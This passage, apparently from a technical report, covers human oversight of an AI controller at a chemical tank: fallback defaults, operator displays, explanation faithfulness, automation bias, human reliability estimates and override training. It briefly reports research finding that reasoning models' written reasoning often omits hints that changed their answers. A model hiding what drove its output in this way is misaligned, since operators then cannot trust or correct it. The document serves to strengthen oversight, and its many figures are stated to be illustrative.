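The designer should assume that some handover requests will go unanswered and choose a default action for them in advance. If one handover in ten gets no reply and the probability of a real hazard is 1 per cent, keeping the plant running by default adds $500,000 to the expected cost of each handover, compared with about $99,000 for shutting down.

A sensible default is whatever the AI should do if there were no operator. With the earlier figures for staged responses, that means cutting the feed if the probability is between 0.025 and 0.9 per cent, and shutting down if it is higher. Since the probabilities are unreliable, the designer should favour the safe state when the evidence conflicts.

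The AI can also cut the feed while it waits. At the same costs, doing both costs less than asking alone once the probability passes about 0.5 per cent. The robot system designed by Zhong and colleagues also stops before it asks a person. Engineers verify the stop in advance for every state in the operating envelope, so the robot can always become safe without waiting for a reply.

The deadline for the default has to come from the time budget. In the drift, the AI could ask by minute 75, repeat the request with a louder alarm at minute 100 and cut the feed at minute 120, 15 minutes before the last useful moment. An operator who is still waiting for the laboratory should be able to postpone the cut, but only until minute 135. Without that limit, a busy operator could keep postponing the cut just to silence the alarm. The timer and the feed cut should run on equipment separate from the AI so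 that they still work if the AI crashes.

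## Helping the operator judge an AI that is hard to interpret

An operator who gets a handover message about the warming tank has to decide whether the tank is in trouble, whether the AI controller is wrong, and which action is safer. The tank's instruments can usually show whether it is losing cooling. Which action is safer depends on the consequences of each and the time left, but here it is normally safer to shut the feed. The operator has to judge the AI mainly when it recommends something riskier, such as keeping the feed on.

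Even then, evidence about the plant is often more useful than evidence about the model. Suppose the AI gives a 0.3 per cent probability that the pump is failing and otherwise blames a drifting probe. This is slightly above the 0.2 per cent threshold for shutting down. The operator looks at a second probe that the AI doesn't use. For illustration, say the second probe also shows a rise 95 per cent of the time if the pump is failing, but only 2 per cent of the time if the first probe is drifting. The new odds of a pump failure are

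old odds × 0.95/0.02

if the second probe is rising. The probability goes up to about 12 per cent, and the operator should shut the feed. If the second probe is steady, the multiplier is 0.05/0.98, the probability drops to about 0.015 per cent, and the feed can stay on.

An explanation from the AI changes these odds only if the AI explains its wrong diagnoses noticeably differently from its right ones. If its explanations are equally convincing either way, the multiplier is 1 and the operator learns nothing about the pump from them.

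Sometimes the operator can't tell whether the AI is wrong. Adelard notes that a wrong but plausible output may show no symptoms, and that a good plan can begin with steps that look like a fault. The operators at Yokkaichi faced the second problem when they telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI.

### A display built around the plant

These decisions suggest a display that shows mostly the plant, with a few facts about the AI. The readings below are invented.

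| On the display | Example at the tank | What it helps the operator judge |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments independent of the AI | Protection system's probe at 84 °C; cooling-water flow at 60 per cent of normal | Whether the tank is really losing cooling |
| Margin and time to each limit | Highest temperature without cooling: 126 °C; limit: 150 °C; about 8 minutes left | How urgent the problem is |
| Predicted and observed response | After the last valve movement, predicted a fall of 1 °C; observed a rise of 2 °C | Whether the AI's model of the tank still fits |
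| AI's present goal and next action | Hold 80 °C; raise the feed by 5 per cent in three minutes | Whether to step in beforehand |
| Limits of the operating envelope | Cooling water at 4 °C; AI tested only above 6 °C | Whether the AI's past record is relevant |

A simple estimate of the time to a limit is the remaining margin divided by the present rate of change. In a runaway, this estimate is too long because the rise accelerates. If a tank is 10 °C below a limit and warming by 1 °C a minute, the display would show ten minutes, but if the rate doubles every three minutes, the tank reaches the limit in about five. The display should therefore also show a pessimistic time, calculated by a program separate from the AI.

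Comparing predicted and observed responses tests the AI without looking inside it. In the table, the gap is 3 °C. If the usual error is 0.3 °C, this is ten times normal and something has clearly changed, though the gap can't show whether the cause is the pump, the jacket or the AI. The software must store each prediction before the action, because an account produced afterwards can always be made to fit.

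Showing the operator the AI's goal and next action matters because automation that works out of sight can surprise people. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) points out that engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses. In network design it describes a system the user doesn't notice, while in human factors it describes one whose workings the user can see. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, was transparent in the first sense, and emails with the regulator show that this was intentional. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, data from a single faulty sensor set it off repeatedly, and 346 people died.

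Hidden automation is still reasonable where it is simple and fail-safe. Operators don't need an explanation of every adjustment a PID loop makes. But an AI that keeps opening the cooling valve in response to a faulty probe is worryingly similar to MCAS, and the operator should be able to see that it is doing this.

Adelard also wants operators to be able to tell AI-generated information from more trustworthy readings. This is hardest when the AI's purpose is to make plant data easier to read, because confident, well-written text can seem more reliable than it is. Operators should also be able to review logs of the AI's actions and return it to a trusted state.

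Operators also need a way to raise a vague concern. Adelard distinguishes noticing that something may be wrong from confirming an error, and wants operators to challenge the system even if an investigation then finds no fault. At the tank, a "query" button could save the current readings and alert an engineer without the operator having to give a reason.

### Three kinds of explanation

Explanations differ in how accurately they describe the way the AI produced its output, a property researchers call faithfulness. The output can be wrong even when the explanation is faithful.

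An operator can see why a decision tree or a short list of rules made a recommendation by reading it. If a tree recommends shutting the feed because the second probe is above 84 °C and the water flow is below 70 per cent, those tests are the cause of the recommendation, and the operator can check each against an instrument. This works only while the model is small, because nobody can follow a tree with thousands of branches during an alarm flood. Adelard accepts that decision trees are easier for people to understand, but many tasks that owners want AI for are too complicated for a small tree.

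Feature attributions divide a large model's output among its inputs. One common method uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each input over every possible order. Suppose the AI estimates the tank's unreacted share from temperature and feed rate. With both at their usual values it estimates 4.0 per cent. With only today's low temperature it estimates 5.0, with only today's high feed 4.6, and with both 6.6. The temperature's share of the increase is

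½ × [(5.0 − 4.0) + (6.6 − 4.6)] = 1.5 percentage points

and the feed's is 1.1, which together account for the whole 2.6-point rise.

These numbers describe the model, which may be wrong about the tank. If the probe reads low, the attribution will still correctly assign 1.5 points to temperature, even though the tank isn't cold. The result also depends on what counts as a usual value, and the method may feed the model combinations of readings that could never occur in a real tank. Some attribution methods don't even describe the model well. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, and some widely used methods still highlighted nearly the same parts of each picture.

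A language model can write its explanation in ordinary English, which is easier to read but harder to test. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This working can influence the answer, but it may leave out other things that did too. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models may behave differently, so an owner would have to test the version in use.

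Engineers can test an AI's explanation by changing the evidence it cites. If the AI diagnoses a drifting probe and cites a second probe's steady reading, engineers can run the same case with the second reading rising. If the diagnosis stays the same, the steady reading probably didn't decide it. This test belongs in development, since an operator in the middle of an upset doesn't have time for it.

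### How far to rely on explanations

Adelard doubts that current AI can meaningfully explain why it produced an output. It also thinks a model is unlikely ever to explain its own behaviour in terms that make sense to people, because that behaviour comes from data and not from a structured understanding of the plant. Adelard would give operators only explanations that are correct and that they can understand, and it says today's "explainable" methods don't meet that standard.

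This seems right about faithfulness but too pessimistic about usefulness. The strongest model in Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant often found the right cause. An operator can treat such a diagnosis like a colleague's suggestion and check the facts in it. "The second probe is steady and the water flow is normal" is helpful if true, even if it isn't what led the model to its answer. A sentence such as "the pattern resembles earlier probe faults" gives the operator nothing to check.

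Faithfulness matters much more to an engineer repairing the model or investigating an accident. Skraaning and colleagues similarly distinguish operators, who need automation whose behaviour they can understand and predict, from owners and regulators, who need to trace how a failure happened so that it doesn't recur. An attribution that is too slow and technical for the control room may still help with that tracing. Adelard suggests research to define what explainability should mean in nuclear operations.

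### Experiments with operators, volunteers and clinicians

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) used a nuclear control-room simulator to test whether showing licensed operators what automation was doing helped them. The operators benefited in two experiments where the automation controlled individual components, such as a valve or pump, but not in a third where it carried out the steps of a procedure. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution about extending the transparency principle to automation that acts more like an agent.

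For the tank, a display of the AI's intended cooling setpoint resembles the case that worked, while an AI that chooses and runs a shutdown sequence is closer to the one that didn't. An operator may easily see what one valve is doing but find it much harder to judge whether step six of a plan still makes sense.

Most research outside nuclear plants finds that transparency helps. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes studies in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones when they could see more of the automation's reasoning. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a large improvement in accuracy and a medium one in speed. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation. Depending on a system that is usually right improves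 average performance, but the operator still needs protection in the unusual cases when the system is wrong.

The situation-awareness agent-based transparency model, a popular design scheme, divides the information shown to the operator into three levels: the automation's goals and proposed actions, its reasoning, and the outcomes it expects, with their uncertainty. Skraaning and colleagues found the evidence for it unconvincing. Task performance didn't reliably improve from one level to the next, and results for workload and awareness were weak or mixed. The tests used military decision aids, and different researchers put different information at the same level. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency typically helps, but that some studies found no benefit, and in others people became more inclined to agree with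 the automation and used it less accurately.

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to our tank. The researchers divided 92 volunteers into four groups of 23, and each group handled three emergencies in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The groups differed in whether the alarms had priorities and whether instructions came on paper, on a screen or from an AI. The AI combined a Bayesian network, which calculates the probabilities of linked causes and effects, with reinforcement learning.

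The group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated its procedural support slightly higher than the others did. This is a mild reason not to assume that people will prefer AI advice, but a rating is a poor guide to who controlled the plant best, and Amazu and colleagues left performance for later analysis. A short earlier paper on the same simulator, *Dynamic Influence Diagram Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Mietkiewicz et al.), described preliminary results for the AI advice as promising. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) later used the formaldehyde simulator to look for behaviour that predicts whether an operator will respond correctly to an alarm. It identified some useful measures, which might one day be used to detect that an operator needs help before they make a mistake.

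Evidence from many kinds of work suggests that pairing a person with an AI doesn't always work better than using one of them alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, many with online participants. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Combinations tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference.

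This average covers tasks such as spotting fake reviews, where the human and the AI usually see the same information. A control-room operator can phone a fitter or read a gauge that the AI has no access to. This is a good reason to hope for better results in a plant, and to give the operator information the AI lacks.

The most direct test of whether explanations help people when an AI's advice is wrong comes from medicine. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports a randomised study of clinicians across 13 American states. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations highlighted parts of chest X-rays, which is a type of feature attribution. The study did not test whether a list of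 checkable facts would work better.

Trained operators are scarce, and a lot of control-room research therefore uses other people. *Novices as models of expert operators* explains that the US nuclear regulator's programme has used college students in place of licensed operators to get large enough samples. Students can show whether a screen is confusing, but they are less useful for testing whether an operator with twenty years at the plant will notice that an AI's diagnosis feels wrong.

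### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Stein divides automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. If the AI doesn't flag the three-hour drift and the operator doesn't look at the heat balance, the operator makes an error of omission. If the AI reports a probe fault and the operator keeps the feed on although the water flow has halved, the operator makes an error of commission.

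Expertise reduces both kinds without eliminating them. In several controlled studies that Stein cites, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after automated advice 6 to 11 per cent of the time. In one flight-simulator study, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert then did so. Asking operators whether they would challenge the AI is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will.

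Adelard mentions frequent false alarms as a cause of distrust, along with errors that users see early on, particularly in tasks they think are easy. If an AI misreads an obvious valve fault in its first week, operators may ignore its sound advice about composition drift a year later.

A simple count of mistakes doesn't properly show either problem. Suppose that on 100 occasions the AI recommends keeping the feed on, and five of those recommendations are wrong because the pump is failing. The table uses the earlier illustrative costs of $500 million for a missed hazard and $1 million for a needless shutdown.

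| Operator's habit | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Total mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 5 | 0 | 5 | $2,500 million |
| Rejects one in five, without checking | 4 | 19 | 23 | $2,019 million |
| Checks an independent reading | 1 | 5 | 6 | $505 million |

Accepting all of the AI's advice leads to the fewest mistakes but the highest cost. Rejecting advice at random costs slightly less here, but it loses 19 batches to catch one hazard. The operator should reject advice much more often when it is wrong than when it is right, and simply telling them to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, won't achieve this.

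### Remedies and the time they take

One remedy is to have operators record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think?*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, with 199 online participants who answered questions about food. As a group, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so operators may look for ways around them.

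The recorded diagnoses would also give engineers the examples of human judgement, uninfluenced by the AI, that they need to train a system to defer. But people may defend their first answer, so operators could also record on the form which reading would change their mind.

A second assessor helps more if they haven't already seen the AI's answer. If two people each miss one in five AI errors and judge independently, they will both miss 4 per cent of the errors. If reading the same AI explanation makes the second person miss three in five of the errors that the first missed, they will both miss 12 per cent. Stein cites experiments in which teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag, and warns that each member may assume someone else has checked. The second person therefore needs a separate task, such as diagnosing the tank from the override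 panel alone.

Required checks are the easiest remedy to specify. For example, the operator might have to enter the water flow from an instrument the AI doesn't use before accepting its advice to keep the feed on. The students in Manzey and colleagues' alarm experiments checked less when they had more work. Requiring the check might prevent that, or operators might get into the habit of typing the expected number. Stein reports that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but that having to follow a procedure didn't give the same protection.

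The time costs below are again illustrative.

| Remedy | Minutes added in the runaway | Minutes added in the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Operator diagnoses before seeing the AI's answer | 1 | 5 |
| Second person assesses separately | 5 | 20 |
| Operator enters one independent reading | ½ | 1 |
| **Margin available** | **1** | **45** |

The drift leaves plenty of time for all three remedies, and the second person can work while the first waits for the laboratory. In the runaway, only entering a reading leaves any time to spare, and the operator was already late three times in ten without it. The designer should use all three remedies for slow decisions and leave the fast one to the trip. None of the remedies should be compulsory for advice that moves the plant towards its safe state, such as shutting the feed.

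### Limiting advice when the operator is overloaded

The same remedies may be too much for an operator who already has thirty alarms to deal with. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, propose a system for nuclear control rooms that predicts how overloaded the operator is and restricts the AI accordingly. It works in five steps:

1. A neural network identifies the plant event from live readings.
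2. Software matches the emergency procedure to the buttons and screens the operator will need.
3. A simulation of human thinking, built on an established psychological model called ACT-R, estimates how long the operator will take and how heavy the mental load will be.
4. A language model estimates the chance of a mistake from conditions such as complexity and stress.
5. A "safety gate" combines the estimates. If the risk is low, the AI may help with minor screen navigation. If it is high, the AI may only make suggestions, with an explanation of the risk, and the operator must approve each action.

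The time estimate in step 3 follows guidance from the US nuclear regulator. It treats the operator's time as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The chance of being too late is then

1 − Φ[ln(available time/median time)/0.28]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the runaway, the operator has nine minutes and typically needs eight, which gives about 34 per cent. If approving an AI suggestion takes another 30 seconds, the figure is about 42 per cent.

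The gate's main weakness is that it requires more decisions from the operator just when it predicts that the operator can't cope with the existing ones. Requiring approval keeps the AI from acting alone, but a hurried operator may approve without checking. At the tank, only actions that move it away from the safe state should need approval.

The estimates may also arrive late. Xiao and colleagues report that step 4 takes up to 150 seconds, more than a quarter of the nine minutes the operator has in the runaway. They list faster processing as future work.

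The evidence so far is thin. Xiao and colleagues say they recruited three graduate students, but later refer to six participants. They collected about three hours of data on a full-scale simulator of a Chinese high-temperature reactor. They report that predicted times agreed well with measured times, and predicted workloads with the participants' own ratings. But they didn't compare decisions made with and without the gate, so the trial isn't evidence that the gate prevents mistakes. The gate has yet to be tested with working crews.

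The workload score can also understate overload. For the busiest of three operators, the model put mental demand and time pressure at their maximum of 100, but the overall score was only about 56 because it averaged in low scores for physical demand and frustration. A gate with a threshold of 60 on the overall score would have treated this operator as having spare capacity.

Jamieson and Skraaning caution more generally that human-factors models have been of little use for predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control. NuHF-Claw also adds several layers of software that can be wrong about the operator as well as the plant. In slides from a talk, published by SINTEF (2024), Skraaning warns that multiple layers of advanced automation may increase the risk of failures that spread through the whole system.

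The proposal's map of procedures and screens could be useful even without a live gate. It showed that one set of valve checks took 11 consecutive interactions. A designer can fix that before the plant starts up by putting the valves on one screen.

For the tank, a fixed rule could replace much of what the gate does. Once more than ten alarms have arrived in ten minutes, a common definition of an alarm flood, the AI's display would show only the independent readings, the time left before each limit is reached, and one recommendation. Everything else would go to a log. The rule would sometimes hide a useful message from an operator who had time to read it, but engineers could test it by counting alarms, without estimating the operator's state of mind.

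## Measuring and maintaining the operator's ability to override

An override panel and a clear display protect the stirred tank only if operators notice the AI controller's errors and act in time. Engineers use human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate how often people fail at such tasks. HRA began with studies of weapons work in the 1950s and later spread to nuclear power stations. Its estimates are rough, and operators who rarely run the plant by hand lose skill, so the owner also has to keep them in practice and test them.

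### Estimating how often an operator fails

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* describes it and gives estimated error probabilities for many control-room tasks. An analyst splits a job into steps, draws them as a tree of successes and failures, assigns each step an error probability and combines the probabilities.

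In the handbook, failure to diagnose a problem is almost certain in the first minute after the first signal and becomes much less likely over the next hour. SPAR-H, a simpler method that the US regulator, the NRC, published in 2005, divides the time into bands. The analyst starts with a 1 per cent chance of failing to diagnose the problem and multiplies it by a factor for the time available. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), reproduces the SPAR-H worksheets.

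| Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier | Chance of failure if all else is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | – | 100% |
| Up to two-thirds of the usual time | 10 | 10% |
| About the usual time | 1 | 1% |
| Up to twice the usual time, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| More than twice the usual time, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.01% |

Seven other factors, such as stress, complexity and training, have their own multipliers. The probability of error in carrying out the action starts at 0.1 per cent and has a similar list of multipliers.

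In the 12-minute runaway, the operator has five minutes for a diagnosis that usually takes four, so the time multiplier is 1. High stress and moderate complexity each double the chance of a failed diagnosis, bringing it to 4 per cent. The action adds 0.2 per cent, for a total of 4.2 per cent. In the three-hour drift, the operator could spend up to 90 minutes on a diagnosis that usually takes 45. If everything else is ordinary, diagnosis and action each contribute 0.1 per cent, for a total of 0.2 per cent.

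The figure for the runaway looks too low. The simple bell curve used earlier gave a three in ten chance of responding too late, about seven times this figure. SPAR-H's time bands are too coarse to reflect a margin of one minute.

The worksheets also have no entry for bad advice from an AI. The nearest is the factor for displays and controls, which is 50 if they are "missing/misleading". Multiplying everything together would then give a probability of 200 per cent, so when three or more factors make matters worse, SPAR-H uses

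P = NF/[N(F − 1) + 1]

where N is the starting value and F is the product of the multipliers. With N at 0.01 and F at 2 × 2 × 50 = 200, the chance of a failed diagnosis is 67 per cent. Two competent analysts could therefore get 4 per cent and 67 per cent for the same operator, depending on whether they count the AI's wrong diagnosis as a misleading display.

### Dependence between the AI and the operator

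THERP deals with linked failures separately. Suppose a person would fail at a task with probability p if nothing had gone wrong before it. When the previous task has failed, the handbook raises p according to one of five levels of dependence:

- zero: p
- low: (1 + 19p)/20
- moderate: (1 + 6p)/7
- high: (1 + p)/2
- complete: 1

Each formula is a weighted average of p and 1, where 1 means certain failure. At high dependence the weights are equal, which is equivalent to assuming that half the time the second failure follows automatically from the first.

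The formulas describe successive human tasks, but they can also show what happens when an AI's error misleads the operator. In an invented case, the AI makes a hazardous error 0.5 times a year, and an independent operator misses 1 per cent of these errors. The protection system fails on 1 in 100 demands.

| Dependence | Errors the operator misses | Uncaught by the operator, per year | Uncaught by the protection system too |
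|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 0.005 | Once in 20,000 years |
| Low | 6% | 0.03 | Once in 3,400 years |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.08 | Once in 1,300 years |
| High | 50.5% | 0.25 | Once in 400 years |
| Complete | 100% | 0.5 | Once in 200 years |

Going from zero to high dependence makes an accident 50 times as likely, even though the AI and the protection system haven't changed. Better training helps very little at high dependence. An operator who would miss 0.1 per cent of errors at zero dependence still misses just over 50 per cent at high dependence, because the formula never gives less than a half. The owner would gain more from giving the operator evidence that doesn't come through the AI.

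The figures in the last column also hold only if every hazardous error eventually reaches a trip limit. If one in ten errors is like the cold tank, where unreacted feed builds up while all readings look normal, the protection system never trips on those errors. With high dependence, the accident rate rises from once in 400 years to about once in 36 years.

SPAR-H has a table for choosing the level of dependence between two tasks, based on whether the same crew performs both, whether they are close together in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether new cues arrive in between. An AI's diagnosis and the operator's response to it are close in time and, in effect, on the same screen. The table was not designed to determine whether the AI counts as part of the same crew. If the analyst treats it as part of the crew, dependence is complete and the operator misses all of the AI's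 errors. If the analyst treats it as a different crew, dependence is moderate and the operator misses 15 per cent of them.

The SPAR-H rule for longer chains is easier to apply. If the shift supervisor checks the operator's decision, the supervisor's mistake would be the third failure in a row, and SPAR-H requires analysts to assume at least moderate dependence. A supervisor who would miss 1 per cent of errors alone is then assumed to miss at least 15 per cent. In the high-dependence case, the supervisor's check reduces uncaught errors from 0.25 to about 0.04 a year, a sevenfold improvement. Treating the supervisor's mistakes as independent would have given a hundredfold improvement.

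### How uncertain the numbers are

The weights in the dependence formulas have no documented basis. Yang and Park (2026) note in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from a simulator experiment in which student operators started up a nuclear plant. For pairs of actions, they counted how many of the students who failed the first action also failed the second. Their eight published examples give dependence of between 20 and 100 per cent, compared with THERP's 5 per cent for low, 14 for moderate and 50 for high. But these estimates come from very small numbers of students. In one pair, only one student out of 16 failed the first action, and that student also failed the second.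 This counts as 100 per cent, but it is also statistically compatible with a true rate below 3 per cent. Every example also includes at least one student who failed both actions, which pushes the estimates up.

In a preliminary result, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions were in different parts of the interface. For the tank, this weakly supports putting the operator's independent readings on a separate panel.

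The AI's error rate is no easier to establish. If errors occur at random, an owner needs about six years without one to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.5 a year. The Yokkaichi controller's reported four years without a model-related problem would support a rate below about 0.75 a year at the same confidence level. Retraining the model weakens that evidence, because the record comes from the model before it was changed.

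Suppose the AI makes between 0.1 and 2 errors a year, the operator misses 6 to 50 per cent of them, and the protection system fails 0.5 to 2 per cent of the time. The accident rate is then between once in 33,000 years and once in 50. The true values are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, but the uncertainty is still too large for a 20 per cent better calculated figure to justify choosing one design over another. A 50-fold difference, like the one between zero and high dependence, is large enough to act on.

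### What newer methods change

The NRC's newer family of methods, IDHEAS, is meant to make such estimates less dependent on the analyst. The NRC's technical report on the version for nuclear plants at power describes a structured task analysis based on crew response diagrams, which map what a crew has to do and where it could go wrong. The method draws on research into how people perceive, understand and decide, and has a separate model for uncertainty about time. That model would help with the runaway, where running out of time is probably a bigger danger than misreading the evidence. The failure probabilities still come from a panel of experts.

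A companion NRC report gathers data for these methods, including evidence on task dependence, recovery from errors and variation in the time people take. The data make it easier to trace a number to its source, but a well-documented figure for a conventional control room may still be wrong for one with an AI.

None of these methods appears to have been validated for operators catching AI errors. Bye argues that most modern HRA methods should still work because they start from the human role rather than the technology behind the display. He accepts that automation can create new kinds of failure but doubts that AI adds more. His argument is reasonable where the AI only filters alarms or holds a level. A reasoning model seems different because, unlike ordinary automation, it can justify its output with a fluent, specific explanation that is wrong. Bye offers no validation data, and the SPAR-H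 example shows how much depends on whether these methods still work.

Simulator studies with an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong could provide some of the missing data on operators' ability to override. They could be modelled on two existing studies. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues) compared a simplified version of THERP with the results of simulator examinations. *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (Jung, 2024) used simulator data to study how long crews take to diagnose unexpected events and what errors they make.

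### Why automation takes away the practice

All these estimates assume that the operator still knows how to run the plant. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation undermines this assumption. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. But operators learned to run the plant by doing the work that is now automated.

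Manual skill fades first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth. Someone who has only watched the automation for years may have become inexperienced again. When the process behaves oddly, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged a valve adjustment. Something is usually wrong when operators have to take over, so they need more skill than average.

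Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need time to build a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but the runaway is over in 12 minutes.

Monitoring an automated plant is a poor substitute for operating it. Even a motivated person can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, and Bainbridge observes that people told to log readings can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also foresaw that the first generation of operators would hide the problem, because they bring skills from manual operation that their successors never acquire. Bye raises the same worry about people who have only ever monitored and reviewed.

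Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify where these ironies persisted. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that the usual remedies, including training and procedures, can also make the problem worse. Bainbridge gives the example of plants that train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

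### Does more automation make its failures worse?

Experiments partly support Bainbridge. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but people performed worse when it failed. This decline was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. An AI that recommends setpoints is already choosing actions, even if a person approves each one.

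Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the same trade-off with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear simulator. They questioned whether results from simpler laboratory tasks apply to complex work, where crews have procedures, colleagues and years of training. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails.

The nuclear participants were much more like plant operators than most laboratory volunteers, so their results are worth taking seriously. But licensed nuclear crews train regularly on simulators, and that training may be what protects them. The study can't show how a chemical operator would perform after four years of watching a controller that almost never failed. An owner shouldn't assume either result and can test the crew that will be on shift at fairly low cost.

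### Keeping the skill in use

A programme for the tank might look like this. The frequencies are illustrative.

| Activity | How often | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator runs the tank without the AI | Two hours a month | Keeps manual skill and a feel for the process |
| Simulator session with an unannounced AI error | Twice a year per operator | Tests whether operators catch wrong advice |
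| Emergency shutdown drill | Every three months | Makes the response to a runaway automatic |
| Full test of the override equipment | Once a year | Finds hidden faults |
| Repeat of the relevant tests | After retraining the AI or changing its display | Replaces results that no longer apply |

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, with simulator practice where this is impractical. If five operators at a plant like Yokkaichi each ran the column by hand for two hours a month instead, it would be under manual control about 1.4 per cent of the time. Assuming the AI uses 40 per cent less steam than manual control, this would raise total steam use by just under 1 per cent. However, at one round of adjustments every 15 minutes, each operator would make only eight rounds a month, as many as operators used to make in two hours of a fully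 manual shift.

Operators should practise on the live plant when the margins are wide, no other work is going on and the trips are active. This practice can't cover a runaway. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. For slower failures, an operator might "buy time" with a manual response practised until it needs no thought, which at the tank would be pressing the override button.

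A basic simulator is enough to teach operators how the plant normally behaves. They need a realistic one to practise fast, accurate reactions, and one that shows how the plant changes over time to practise recognising gradual faults. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, but trainers can use rare faults that the operators don't know about, so that the operators practise working out an unfamiliar problem instead of recalling a drill.

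### Putting wrong advice into the simulator

Operators who know that an exercise is about AI errors will look for them, so the errors should come unannounced, for example in a session that seems to be about starting the tank. They should also be plausible enough that the operator has to judge whether to override the AI. A reported tank temperature of 900 °C is too obviously wrong to test that judgment. A better test is an AI that attributes a real cooling failure to a drifting probe.

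Some sessions should test the transfer of control between the AI and the operator. Mascherona and colleagues used a hazard-analysis method to list ways this transfer can fail in small reactors, and several of these failures make good exercises for the tank.

| What goes wrong | Exercise at the tank | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| The AI never asks for help | It keeps opening the cooling valve as dirt builds up in the jacket | Notice the trend and suspend the AI |
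| The AI asks too late | The handover arrives at minute 125 of the drift | Cut the feed first, then investigate |
| The operator doesn't complete the takeover | The mode display changes but the relay sticks | Check the valve positions, then trip the tank |
| The operator takes over without need | The AI makes an odd but correct move | Check, then leave it running |
| The operator hands control back too soon | The readings look normal but the cause remains | Keep the AI suspended |

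A few sessions should also disable part of the display. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025) provides guidance for NRC reviewers on how such faults affect operators.

Bye proposes what he calls a wild idea of using a language model's tendency to make things up to give operators good and bad advice at random, so that they have to stay active. Bainbridge warned in 1983 against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which computer help made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their work. Bainbridge is surely right about live plants, where a deliberately false message about a cooling pump could arrive just as the pump began to fail. The idea is worth using on a simulator,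 provided that most of the AI's advice is still correct.

Simulator results will probably still overstate how well operators catch the AI's errors. With one recommendation per eight-hour shift and 0.5 hazardous errors a year, the real AI makes a hazardous error about once in 2,200 recommendations. No simulator session can recreate the two years of good advice that would typically come before such an error. A 10 per cent miss rate on the simulator is therefore better treated as a minimum for the miss rate on shift.

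### What to measure

Detection time is the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the operator questioning the AI. The slow results matter more than the average because the average operator already reacts in time during the runaway. An override is correct if the operator rejects a wrong recommendation early enough to prevent harm, and wrong if the operator rejects a right one. Recovery covers what happens after an override, including how close the tank came to its limit and how long it took to return to normal.

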